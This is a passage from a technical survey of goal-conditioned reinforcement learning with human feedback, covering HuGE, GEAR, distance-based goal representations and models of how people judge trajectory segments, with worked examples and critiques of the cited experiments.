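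Some of ReQRL's improvement comes from design choices other than the distance. It uses a two-level policy, in which one part proposes waypoints and the other moves towards them, and the researchers chose in advance which coordinates of the state matter for the goal. Although ReQRL has the best results on long journeys, it does not solve the problem of the risky short cut, because it assumes a deterministic environment, as its predecessor did. The reported tests did not include the mazes with teleporters.

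### Describing the goal by its distances

Distances can also help decide whether two goals are the same. Park and colleagues describe a goal by the temporal distances to it from every other state, which they call a dual goal representation. They prove that this description contains enough information for an optimal policy, and that two images of the same underlying situation have the same description even if they differ in irrelevant ways, such as camera noise. In practice, the agent can't list every distance, so it learns a short vector for each state and another for each goal, so that their product approximates a transformed version of the distance. It then uses the goal's vector in place of the goal.

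Across 13 OGBench tasks in which the agent observes the state directly, this raised the average success rate of one standard algorithm from 34% to 41%. The best alternative representation reached 35%. When the agent observed images instead, the new representation matched or beat the original goals on five of seven tasks but failed completely on two puzzles, where the same algorithm with unprocessed goal images succeeded 22% and 65% of the time. Park and colleagues attribute these failures to processing the goal image separately from the current one, because their algorithm also failed without the new representation when it processed the two images separately.

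A representation of this kind could remove camera noise from the goal image that a person picks in dynamical distance learning, but it would keep the position of the fingers. Moving the fingers takes time, so two images with the valve at the same angle and the fingers in different places have different distances from other states, and therefore different descriptions. The agent can learn from experience how long each change takes, but it needs the person to indicate which changes matter.

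## Learning the distance from human comparisons of states

In dynamical distance learning, each state a person chooses serves as the goal only until they choose another. If the person leaves, the agent keeps practising the last goal it received. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), introduced in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023), instead trains a model on all the comparisons people have made. The model can then rank new states when nobody is available to compare them.

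A person sees two states that the agent has visited and says which is closer to a given goal. A Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a score. Torne and colleagues use this score only to choose which visited state the agent returns to before it explores further, although it could also serve as a reward or a potential. The policy learns by hindsight relabelling and is never trained to maximise the score. Torne explains this choice in MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* (2023), saying that an agent rewarded with a score learned from unreliable answers "would take the reward function too seriously" and could get stuck.

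### From answers to breadcrumbs

Let f(s, g) be the Bradley-Terry score, which is higher the closer state s is to goal g. A neural network learns it from the answers by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. Torne and colleagues call this network the goal selector. They call the state that the agent returns to a breadcrumb, b, and draw it from the set D of all states reached so far:

p(b | g) = exp(α f(b, g)) / Σ exp(α f(s, g)), where the sum runs over all s in D.

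In the paper, this sampling formula has a minus sign in front of α. The training formula gives closer states higher scores, so taken literally, the minus sign would send the agent back to the states furthest from the goal. The first author, Torne Villasevil, leaves out the minus sign in a master's thesis on the same method. The scores only have to rank states for the same goal, since people never compare states across different goals.

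The number α, an inverse temperature, controls how much the agent relies on the score. If three states have scores 0, 1 and 2, an agent with α = 0 picks each a third of the time. With α = 1 it picks the best state 67% of the time and the worst 9%, and with α = 3 it picks the best 95% of the time. The agent wastes effort on unpromising states if α is low, but a high α makes it depend on a score that may be wrong.

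Random mistakes in people's answers also make the agent rely less on the score, even when α stays the same. If people correctly pick the closer of two states 99% of the time, the gap in scores that best fits their answers is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. At α = 1, the agent then picks the closer state 99 times as often as the other. If people are right only 75% of the time, the gap falls to about 1.1 and the ratio to 3.

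### The training loop

Each round of HuGE goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a goal g from the goals the agent has to learn, and then a breadcrumb b for that goal.
2. The agent follows its policy with b as the goal until it reaches b, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. It then takes random actions for a number of steps, which may lead to new states.
4. The algorithm stores the trajectory and relabels it. For every step t and every later step t + h, it adds an example in which the state is sₜ, the goal is sₜ₊ₕ and the correct action is aₜ.
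5. The policy trains on these examples by maximising log π(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊ₕ). In other words, it learns to imitate the actions that came before each state.
6. If new comparisons have arrived, the goal selector trains on them. Otherwise the loop continues with the current scores.

HuGE trains its policy with goal-conditioned supervised learning, an existing method that treats every trajectory as a demonstration of how to reach the states along it. Unlike the relabelling method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, HuGE estimates no Q-values and uses no reward.

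Relabelled imitation explores poorly by itself. In a maze of nine rooms, Torne and colleagues started the agent in the middle room and gave it goals in the top middle room. An agent trained with relabelled imitation alone had practised reaching other rooms, but it generalised badly from them and walked into the wall. An agent that sought out rarely visited states found the goal room only after exploring all the others. HuGE found it much faster, because the human comparisons indicated which way to go.

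The stopping rule in the second step also matters because an agent that lingers at one state fills its training data with actions that lead nowhere, and the policy then learns to stay there. When the states are positions, the algorithm can detect lingering from the distance between recent states. For camera images, it uses a classifier trained to recognise whether two images are only a few steps apart.

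### Demonstrations as comparisons

A demonstration can train the goal selector as well as the policy. If every step brings the demonstrator closer to the goal, each state is closer than all the states before it. A demonstration of three steps visits four states, so it provides six comparisons, one for each pair. In general, n steps provide n(n + 1)/2 comparisons without a person having to compare any states.

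One demonstration of 100 steps, the length of an episode in the simulated kitchen described below, provides 5,050 comparisons. Five such demonstrations provide 25,250, more than nine times as many as the largest group of human annotators supplied for that task. But these comparisons all come from five paths, so they provide little information about states elsewhere. Some will also be wrong if the demonstrator drops an object or has to turn back.

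Torne and colleagues found that HuGE could improve a policy learned from a few demonstrations. In a four-room navigation task, a policy trained only to imitate two or five demonstrations failed, but succeeded after further training with HuGE. In the kitchen task, the agent's average distance from the goal was 11.38 after imitating five demonstrations and 0.87 after HuGE training.

### Six simulated tasks

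In the main experiments, a program made the comparisons using a hand-written distance function. In two tasks, the agent had to find its way through four rooms or a larger maze. In the others, a robot arm had to push a puck around two walls, open three kitchen doors in order, stack three blocks, or build a small castle from four pieces (a task called Bandu).

The table shows the average final distance to the goal over four runs. Each task has its own scale, so numbers can be compared only within a row. The learned-reward method trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did, then trains a policy to maximise that reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column shows results for PPO with the hand-written distance function as its reward.

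| Task | HuGE | Learned reward | Dynamical distance learning | Relabelled imitation alone | PPO, hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 8.54 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.28 | 11.72 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.63 | 12.87 | 12.75 |

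HuGE came closest to the goal in every task except the maze, where PPO with the hand-written reward did slightly better. It also performed about as well as a version that chose breadcrumbs by the exact distance, so errors in the learned score had little effect on its performance.

Torne and colleagues attribute HuGE's advantage over the learned reward to separating feedback from policy learning. But in block stacking and Bandu, PPO failed just as badly with the exact function that generated the comparisons (last column), so errors in the learned score cannot explain the failure there. Returning to a promising state and exploring from it, as HuGE does, probably mattered more. The two navigation tasks fit the researchers' explanation better, because PPO solved both with the exact function and failed with the learned one. Even so, the two methods differ in their learning algorithm, exploration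 and use of the feedback. A cleaner test would have kept HuGE's exploration and changed only how the policy learns.

### Labels from people

For the kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels through a web page. Most were not robotics experts, and they took less than two minutes on average to give 30 labels. They could answer that they did not know. Training on their labels worked better than training on the program's answers, perhaps because people noticed signs of progress that the hand-written distance function ignored.

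The crowd's labels also gave better results than 1,670 labels from four annotators. Torne Villasevil's thesis gives 1,600 labels and six annotators for the smaller run. Torne and colleagues conclude that a greater variety of annotators does no harm. But the crowd also supplied 60% more labels, so the experiment can't show whether variety helped. The agents also had a head start from five demonstrations.

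HuGE learned two other simulated tasks from human labels without demonstrations. It used 660 labels for the four-rooms task and 2,780 for the pusher task. The learned-reward method failed on the four-rooms task with the same number of labels.

In the four rooms, Torne and colleagues tested the goal selector against a version without it, where the agent went to the state that the person had picked, as in dynamical distance learning. The goal selector needed 40% fewer labels when the queries came every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer when they came every 500. Without it, two of the four runs never succeeded when queries came every 100 episodes, and three of the four never succeeded when they came every 500. Five comparisons per query worked about as well as 20 or 100, but one was too few.

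The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using camera images and five imperfect demonstrations for each. In the first, the robot learned to pick up and place socks from about 130 labels. The paper gives the training time as 20 hours in one place and 30 in another, while the thesis gives 30. In the second, the robot learned to draw the letter U on a magnetic board from 150 labels in about six hours. This task left little room for exploration because every wrong movement left a mark. One annotator provided the labels for each task, although MIT News credits the crowd of 109 with the robot experiments. The paper reports no results for competing methods on the real robot, so these runs show that HuGE can work on hardware but not that it works better than the alternatives.

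### Can wrong answers bias the policy?

Torne and colleagues claim that wrong feedback slows exploration but doesn't bias the policy, which converges to the optimal one even in the worst case. Their main evidence is a test in the four rooms, where the start is about 1.6 units from the goal. They added random noise, at levels from 0.05 to 1, to the distances that the simulated person used. Training took longer with more noise, but the agent still learned to reach the goal.

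At the highest noise level, 1, the simulated person misjudges which of two states is closer to the goal 36% of the time when the states are half a unit apart, about the distance between neighbouring rooms. This assumes that 1 is the standard deviation and that the noise affects each state separately. The score learned from these comparisons had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. An agent that maximised this score could have settled on a wrong peak, whereas HuGE's agent practised reaching all three.

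Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but consistent ones do not. In one test in Torne Villasevil's thesis, consistently wrong labels directed the agent to the room before the goal room, and the agent still learned to reach the goal room. This is encouraging, but the labels led the agent most of the way, so random exploration only had to find the next room. Labels that kept sending the agent back to the start would have been a harder test.

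The claim depends on two assumptions. One is that the agent eventually explores the region around the goal. The sampling formula gives every visited state some chance of selection, but that chance can be tiny. Suppose the agent has visited 1,001 states and can make further progress from only one of them. If people wrongly rank that state below each of the others 99.3% of the time, its score will be about 5 lower than theirs. At α = 1, the agent then picks it about once in 148,000 episodes. The training curves for the four rooms cover only 10,000 episodes (500,000 steps, at 50 steps per episode). The policy would be "unbiased" in that it had learned to reach every state the agent had visited, but it would not have learned to reach the goal.

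The other assumption is that imitating relabelled trajectories produces good routes. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that it need not. They show that the imitating policy chooses actions according to

π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) × Q(s, a, g),

where β(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s while pursuing any goal, and Q measures how likely that action was to lead to g. The policy therefore favours actions that work, but also actions that were common in the data.

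Human answers can affect the policy through β. Suppose a robot stands before two doors, both of which lead to the goal. The left door opens 90% of the time and the right door 30%, so always choosing the left door would succeed in 90% of attempts. If the robot has tried the doors equally often, relabelled imitation picks the left door 75% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.9 is three times 0.5 × 0.3, and the robot reaches the goal in 75% of attempts. Suppose instead that mistaken comparisons favoured breadcrumbs behind the right door, so the robot tried that door 90% of the time. Successes through the left door then make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of all the attempts it learns from, and successes through the right door make up 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The resulting policy picks the left door only 25% of the time and succeeds in 45% of attempts.

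If the robot practised only this goal and trained only on its latest attempts, each further round would triple the odds of choosing the left door, and the policy would approach the best one. But HuGE also collects data on trips to many other breadcrumbs, and relabelling mixes all these trips. Eysenbach and colleagues show that such mixing can cancel the improvement. In their two-task example, one round of training lowers returns by about 13%, and they prove that in some environments performance gets worse with every round. More data or a larger network does not solve the problem. The risk is greatest when different goals require different actions in the same states and when actions have uncertain results.

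Theoretical results are more favourable to HuGE in deterministic environments. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study a family of algorithms that includes goal-conditioned supervised learning. They prove convergence to optimal policies in deterministic environments and near-optimal behaviour in nearly deterministic ones. In other environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a sudden change in performance. The proofs assume a finite number of states and do not account for errors from neural networks or limited data.

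HuGE's policy, as Torne and colleagues describe it, receives only the goal, whereas the policy in the algorithm that Štrupl and colleagues analyse also receives the number of steps in which it should reach the goal. HuGE therefore treats a 40-step path to a state as just as good an example as a four-step path. Removing repeated states helps, but the remaining path may still be longer than necessary.

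The evidence that HuGE tolerates wrong answers is therefore good for random errors in a small, nearly deterministic task, but much weaker for consistent errors or for tasks where actions often fail.

### Reaching the goal, by any route

The separation also means that HuGE can use goal preferences but cannot enforce behaviour preferences. Suppose someone wants a robot to bring a cup to the table without passing close to a vase. They could say that states near the vase are worse, and the agent would pick them less often as breadcrumbs. But any trajectory that passed close to the vase would still become an example of how to reach the table, and the policy would imitate it.

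HuGE needs the goal as a state from the start, rather than learning it from the comparisons, because people judge which states are closer to it and the finished policy must be given a state to reach. In dynamical distance learning, by contrast, a person can steer the agent towards an outcome that they recognise only when they see it.

### GEAR and learning without resets

HuGE assumes that every episode starts from the same place. A simulator can be reset with one command, but in the sock experiment a mechanism had to pull the socks back to their corners. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) introduces GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning), which removes most of the work of resetting. The same policy learns to reach the goal and to return to the start, and the robot alternates between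 the two.

Without resets, a robot may be unable to reach a promising state from where it is. For example, a robot in one corner of a room might pick a state that it has only ever reached from the opposite corner. Its policy hasn't practiced that route, so the robot may get stuck on the way. GEAR therefore considers both how close a candidate state is to the goal and whether the robot can reach it from its current position.

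To measure closeness, GEAR uses human comparisons in the same way as HuGE, but it writes the score as a distance d = −f, which is lower for closer states. To measure reachability, it trains a density model to estimate how often the relabelled data contain a trip from one state to another. The policy learns by imitating these trips, so it should be able to get from s to b if the data contain many such trips.

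Every few steps, GEAR samples visited states and discards those whose density, when paired with the current state, is below a threshold. It picks a subgoal from the rest with probability proportional to exp(−d). If no state passes the threshold, the robot takes random actions.

Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR without resets on four simulated tasks: navigating four rooms, driving a wheeled robot around furniture, pushing an object, and opening and closing a microwave. With a program answering the comparisons, GEAR learned all four and did better than HuGE, relabelled imitation alone, a learned reward and two earlier methods for learning without resets.

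In the pushing task, GEAR's agent also reached a much larger share of its subgoals than HuGE's, even though it had only five steps to reach each one and HuGE's had a whole episode. This fits the explanation that HuGE often picked states its agent couldn't reach. However, GEAR is designed to pick subgoals that are easy to reach, which partly explains the higher rate. Its higher success rate on the tasks themselves is stronger evidence.

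GEAR also learned from people. In the four rooms, it did about as well with 445 labels from 66 paid online workers as with labels from experts. The researchers had included control questions with known answers and excluded 12 of the 78 participants, so the workers' answers were cleaner than those of an unfiltered crowd.

On real hardware, a wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room with 453 labels from 40 people over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl between two corners with 200 labels from 22 people in one hour. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations. In the bowl experiment, a person also had to nudge the bowl out of a corner about once every 30 minutes.

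The density threshold is hard to set. In the four rooms, a value of 5 worked better than 1, 10 or 20. A low threshold lets through states that the robot can't reliably reach, while a high one excludes newly discovered states, which are often the best places to explore from. Balsells and colleagues also warn that density is a valid measure of reachability only in the small class of systems that move slowly enough for momentum not to matter.

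### Learning from failed attempts

Both HuGE and GEAR discard some information when an attempt fails. Suppose a robot sets out for B and ends up at C. Relabelling teaches it that its actions lead to C, but not that they were a poor way to reach B. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that an agent trained this way can reinforce its early habits, because it keeps imitating whatever it already does.

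The method uses every trajectory both to imitate the route to C, as before, and to train the network to predict how likely each action was to lead to B. The target for that prediction is a learned similarity between C and B, based on which states occur close together in the agent's trajectories. If C and B are far apart, the target is low and the agent becomes less likely to repeat those actions when its goal is B. The method matched or outperformed the leading relabelling methods across a range of goal-reaching tasks.

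Zhang and colleagues used no human labels, but their correction would be an obvious addition to HuGE, with the score from human comparisons replacing the learned similarity. However, HuGE's robustness depends on using the comparisons only to guide exploration. With the correction, a wrong comparison could also make the policy avoid actions that lead to the goal.

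## Comparing behaviour and comparing goals

In HuGE, people are asked which of two states is closer to the goal, so there is little doubt about what their answers mean. People comparing two clips of behaviour are usually asked something vaguer, such as which clip they prefer. They may judge what the agent achieved during the clip, how well it acted, or where it ended up. Training a reward model on their answers requires assuming one of these, and if the assumption is wrong, the model can learn the wrong goal even when people answer honestly.

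### Three ways to judge a segment

Take a segment of n steps that starts in state s₀, ends in state sₙ and earns the rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how much the agent lost by not acting optimally. In a deterministic environment without discounting, and with V* as the optimal value,

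regret = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V*(sₙ)).

The first term is the best total available at the start. The bracket contains what the agent collected plus the most it can still collect. Regret is zero if every action in the segment is optimal, and positive otherwise.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest a score that leaves out the starting point:

bootstrapped return = r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ).

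V has no star here because it is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Any of these scores can go into the Bradley-Terry formula, but regret needs its sign reversed because lower regret is better.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has lower regret, and most viewers would probably prefer it.

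### Steps taken and distance left

The scores become simpler when the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so that the optimal value is minus the distance. Write d₀ for the distance to the goal at the start of the segment and dₙ for the distance at its end. The segment collects −n, so

partial return = −n,

regret = −d₀ − (−n − dₙ) = n − (d₀ − dₙ),

bootstrapped return = −(n + dₙ), if the person judges the distance correctly.

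Regret is the number of steps taken minus the reduction in distance to the goal. Bootstrapped return is the negative of the total number of steps, including both those in the segment and those still needed to reach the goal. When two segments have the same length, their step counts cancel in a comparison of bootstrapped returns. Only their end states then matter, so the comparison is equivalent to the one annotators make in HuGE.

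Suppose segment X takes two steps and moves from distance 6 to distance 4. Segment Y also takes two steps but starts and ends at distance 3.

| Score | Segment X | Segment Y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | No preference |
| Regret (lower is better) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | X, with probability 0.88 |
| Bootstrapped return | −(2 + 4) = −6 | −(2 + 3) = −5 | Y, with probability 0.73 |

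People pick X for how the agent moved and Y for where it is. A learner that does not distinguish these reasons could use a vote for X to rank a state four steps from the goal as closer than one three steps away.

The disagreement between regret and bootstrapped return comes entirely from d₀. It disappears if both segments start in the same state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator and harder on a real robot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories instead of segments. In a deterministic environment, all three scores agree on two trajectories that share both their first and last states. However, whole trajectories give the learner less information about which steps made the difference.

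Regret is also connected to potential-based shaping. For a single step from s to s′, minus the regret is −1 + d(s) − d(s′), which is the original reward plus a shaping term with −d as the potential. If people answer by regret but the learner assumes they answer by partial return, it will learn this shaped reward. The optimal policies then stay the same even if people misjudge the distance, provided they judge the states that the clip shows. The learner must also get the reward's constant offset right, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change comparisons of equal-length segments but can make it worthwhile to avoid the goal.

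### What people do

Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After some practice, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers chose many of the pairs because partial return and regret made opposite predictions about them.

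Of 143 participants, 58 failed a comprehension test and another 35 at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. Guessing would give an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on these preferences, compared with 0.62 for predictions based on partial return and 0.57 for predictions based on regret. Even among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that had improved the van's position more.

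An additional analysis fitted a separate weight to each part of the regret formula. Scaled so that the partial return has weight 1, the value of the end state had weight 0.94 and the value of the start state −0.53. The regret model implies a start weight of −1, and the bootstrapped return implies 0. People therefore gave almost full weight to where the van ended up but only about half to where it had started, roughly midway between the two models. With the unscaled weights, a person would choose X over Y only about 55% of the time. A designer who shows such pairs and assumes either model will misinterpret many of the answers.

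Knox and colleagues also trained reward functions on the answers. With large training sets, both partial return and regret led to near-optimal driving, and with smaller ones regret did so more often. Regret also matched or beat a version of the bootstrapped return that used optimal values. For partial return to work, the researchers had to collect extra pairs in which some segments ended early. Without those pairs, the policy learned using partial return was worse than random driving.

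These results show that people look beyond the rewards in the clip. Marklund and Van Roy see the same tendency in the 2017 experiments, where the learned rewards partly reflected future rewards. The exact weights are less certain to apply to other tasks. The participants had learned the true rewards and knew the map, so their estimates of the future were probably good. Three steps on a grid are also easier to judge than a robot's movements.

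### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret-based models assume that people can recognise optimal behaviour, but people often cannot, which is one reason to build a capable agent. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In one segment the robot takes a single step left, and in the other it takes two steps that bring it closer to the treasure. A person who thinks that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left means reappearing on the right, may prefer the step left as a shortcut. If the grid does not wrap around, and the learner uses a correct model of the grid and assumes that the person does too, it can explain this preference only by inferring a reward on the left, when the preference actually came from a false belief about the grid.

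Under the bootstrapped return, the false belief goes into V, the person's estimate of the future, and the reward function r stays correct. The paper's Alignment Theorem makes this precise with two assumptions:

1. Some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones. The futures are infinitely long.
2. The person has some picture of how the world works and how the agent will behave, right or wrong. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future that, according to this picture, would follow from it.

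The theorem then says that some pair (r, V) explains all the person's choices between segments, and that in any pair that does, r expresses their preferences over complete futures. The proof works because beliefs can enter the score in only two places. They determine V, which counts once, at the last state. They also determine the average reward that the person expects in the long run, which the score subtracts from every step. Subtracting a constant from every step does not change the ranking of infinite futures. (The second assumption also requires that segments have no permanent effect in the person's picture, but adding fictitious states to the model relaxes this.)

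The theorem assumes unlimited data. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two artificial judges had the same goal, but one believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and emerge on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 cells, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the compared segments ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

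That shortcut is of little use with a reward of −1 per step, because two segments of equal length that end in the same state are tied unless one spends time at the goal. A related problem occurs early in training, when no segment reaches the goal. The learner can then explain every answer with a constant reward and a suitable V. It learns which states the person believes are close to the goal, but not what the goal is. The theorem avoids this by assuming comparisons between all possible segments, including those that reach the goal.

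Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead the learner to a reward that matches the person's goals.

| The person judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
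| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does best because it includes partial return as a special case, with V set to zero. The middle row assumes that people judge an action by where they expect it to lead, even if the clip shows it leading somewhere else. The shaping argument above assumes that they judge the states they see, which is more favourable to partial return.

The theory thus favours bootstrapped return, while the van experiment slightly favours regret. The experiment is not decisive, because its participants had little reason to hold false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the start state, which would also accommodate the half weight that people gave it. *SP3O* (2026) instead weakens the regret model's assumption, so that people need to understand only what the policy they are watching tends to do, not what the best policy would do.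 For a goal-reaching agent, this would replace the shortest distance to the goal with the number of steps its current policy needs to get there.

### Changing the question

Researchers can try to influence people to express preferences that fit a given model, rather than look for the model that fits people best. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in a series of experiments with the delivery game.

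In the first experiment, the screen displayed either each segment's partial return or its regret. With about 40 people per group, both displays moved the answers strongly towards the corresponding preference model. This shows that people can be influenced, but the method is impractical because computing either number requires the reward that one is trying to learn.

Training people is more practical. Groups of ten learned to calculate either partial return or regret, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs. Both groups followed their model more closely than an untrained group did. When people trained on the van and then answered questions about a spaceship with different rewards, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret. Those who had learned regret reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because the untrained group already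 followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return.

The simplest method was to change the wording of the question, which was tested with nine people per group. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well regret predicted the answers, but the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving more often.

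The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so a good decision could turn out badly. Regret then differs from the change in expected return, which also counts good and bad luck. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" should have led people to answer according to the change in expected return, but its only significant effect was to make their answers fit regret better.

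The wording of the question clearly matters, but its effect is hard to predict, and groups of nine or ten are too small to measure it well. All the participants had learned the reward beforehand, so these experiments do not show how people answer when the goal is their own. None of the experiments asked which segment ends closer to the goal, which is the obvious question for goal-conditioned agents.

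### What a distance leaves out

Some preferences do not fit any of these scores when every step has the same reward. For example, the robot that should bring a cup to the table without passing close to a vase might have a short route of six steps, two of them near the vase, and a safer route of ten. If the reward is −1 per step, the returns are −6 for the short route and −10 for the long one. Both routes start and end in the same place, so they differ by 4 on all three scores, and each score predicts that a person will choose the long route only 1.8% of the time. If someone always chooses the long route, adjusting the distances cannot explain their answers, because the distances cancel.

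Comparing clips of the same two routes can cause worse errors. Suppose one clip ends beside the vase, three steps from the table, and another ends on the detour, six steps away. A person who worries about the vase picks the second. If the learner treats this choice as a judgment of distance, it wrongly estimates that the detour is closer to the table, and the neural network may make the same error in similar states elsewhere.

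This limitation applies to goals that consist of a single state, not to rewards in general. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a preference over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Under this definition, bringing the cup without going near the vase counts as a goal. They prove that a reward function can express any such preference that satisfies five axioms, four of them standard in decision theory. But a goal-conditioned agent usually receives only the state it should reach, so a preference about the route has to be specified in some other way.

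### A local cost inside the distance

One solution is to let steps have different costs. If a step near the vase costs 1 + w instead of 1, the short route costs 6 + 2w and the long one still costs 10. The long route is better when w is greater than 2. The distance from s to g is now the lowest total cost of any route between them. It is still a quasimetric as long as no step has a negative cost.

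*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) describes a system that learns such weights for robots that navigate on a map. The user marks zones, each with a hidden weight. A path's cost is its travel time plus, for each zone, the weight times the number of path segments inside it. The system asks the user to choose between two paths with the same start and goal. In the vase example, choosing the ten-step detour implies that w is at least 2, and choosing to pass the vase rather than take a 16-step detour implies that w is at most 5. Well-chosen questions can narrow this range quickly.

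Zones can also have negative weights, for places where the robot should prefer to drive. But if a step's total cost falls below zero, the robot can keep lowering the cost of its route by driving in circles, like the bicycle with its unbalanced bonus.

How precisely one needs to know w depends on the available routes. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) therefore judges a learned weight by the route it produces, measuring how much higher that route's cost is to the user than the cost of their best route. If the true w is 10 and the learned w is 3, the robot still takes the right route despite the large error. If the true w is 2.1 and the learned w is 1.9, the robot takes the wrong route, but its cost to the user is 10.2 instead of 10, an increase of only 2%.

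The methods for learning distances need only small changes. Dynamical distance learning would add up the costs between two states instead of counting steps, and its general definition already allows this. Quasimetric reinforcement learning would limit the distance across each recorded step to the cost of that step instead of 1.

To learn what a person wants to reach, it helps to show them pairs of segments that have equal length and start in the same state but end in different ones. To learn which route they prefer, the two segments should share both their start and end states, so that what the person expects to happen afterwards doesn't affect the comparison.

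### Relative behavioural attributes

A local cost is convenient when someone can mark the places to avoid, but a preference such as "walk softly" is harder to express as a region. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) instead lets the user adjust named properties of the behaviour, such as softness or step size.

In the first of their two methods, the agent's developers rank clips by each attribute. A Bradley-Terry model learns from these rankings to score how strongly a clip shows the attribute. The developers judge, for example, which of two walks is softer, not which is better, so the same labels can serve users with opposite preferences.

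A second model then learns a reward for any requested combination of attribute strengths, without further human labels. The algorithm draws three clips at random and treats the attribute scores of one as the target. Whichever of the other two has scores closer to the target counts as the preferred clip. After training, a user watches the agent and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the system searches for the right strength by repeatedly halving the range.

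The other method learns a reward without using the scores. Given the current clip, an attribute and a direction, it rewards a small but noticeable change to that attribute in that direction, with everything else left the same. It can handle new attributes more easily, but it needs carefully matched pairs of clips for training.

Guan and colleagues tested both attribute methods on a walking robot, a robot arm, a car changing lanes and a simulated snake, with nine attributes in all. For each task, they drew 20 target behaviours that did not appear in the training data. When the methods succeeded, they needed between 3 and 12 pieces of feedback on average. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons needed between 85 and 162 on three of the tasks and almost never succeeded with the snake.

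These averages exclude the labelling needed to learn the attributes, which took about 200 clips for two of them. That labelling is worthwhile only if the attributes are reused for many users or many adjustments. Success rates for the attribute methods ranged from 55% to 100%, and failures were most common at the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. All the clips were synthetic.

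The attributes also describe how to perform one skill, and the reward does not take a goal state as input. The reward applies to individual states, so it could in principle supply the local cost in a distance if it were rescaled to keep every step's cost above zero. Guan and colleagues did not try this, and a system that did would still need a rule for how many extra steps to accept in exchange for a softer walk.

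### When to ask about behaviour

The best argument for asking only about goals is that people's opinions about behaviour partly reflect their beliefs about what works. In chess, for example, someone who wants to win will usually like clips in which the agent captures the opponent's queen. If the reward model learns to assign reward to the capture itself, the agent may pursue the queen when it could give checkmate. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends in the reward leads to very poor results.

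Asking people about goals also relies on a judgment they make well. They could choose an image of the valve without knowing how to move the robot hand, whereas judging regret requires an idea of the best possible action. If the agent can learn distances from its own experience, it may find routes the person would not have thought of.

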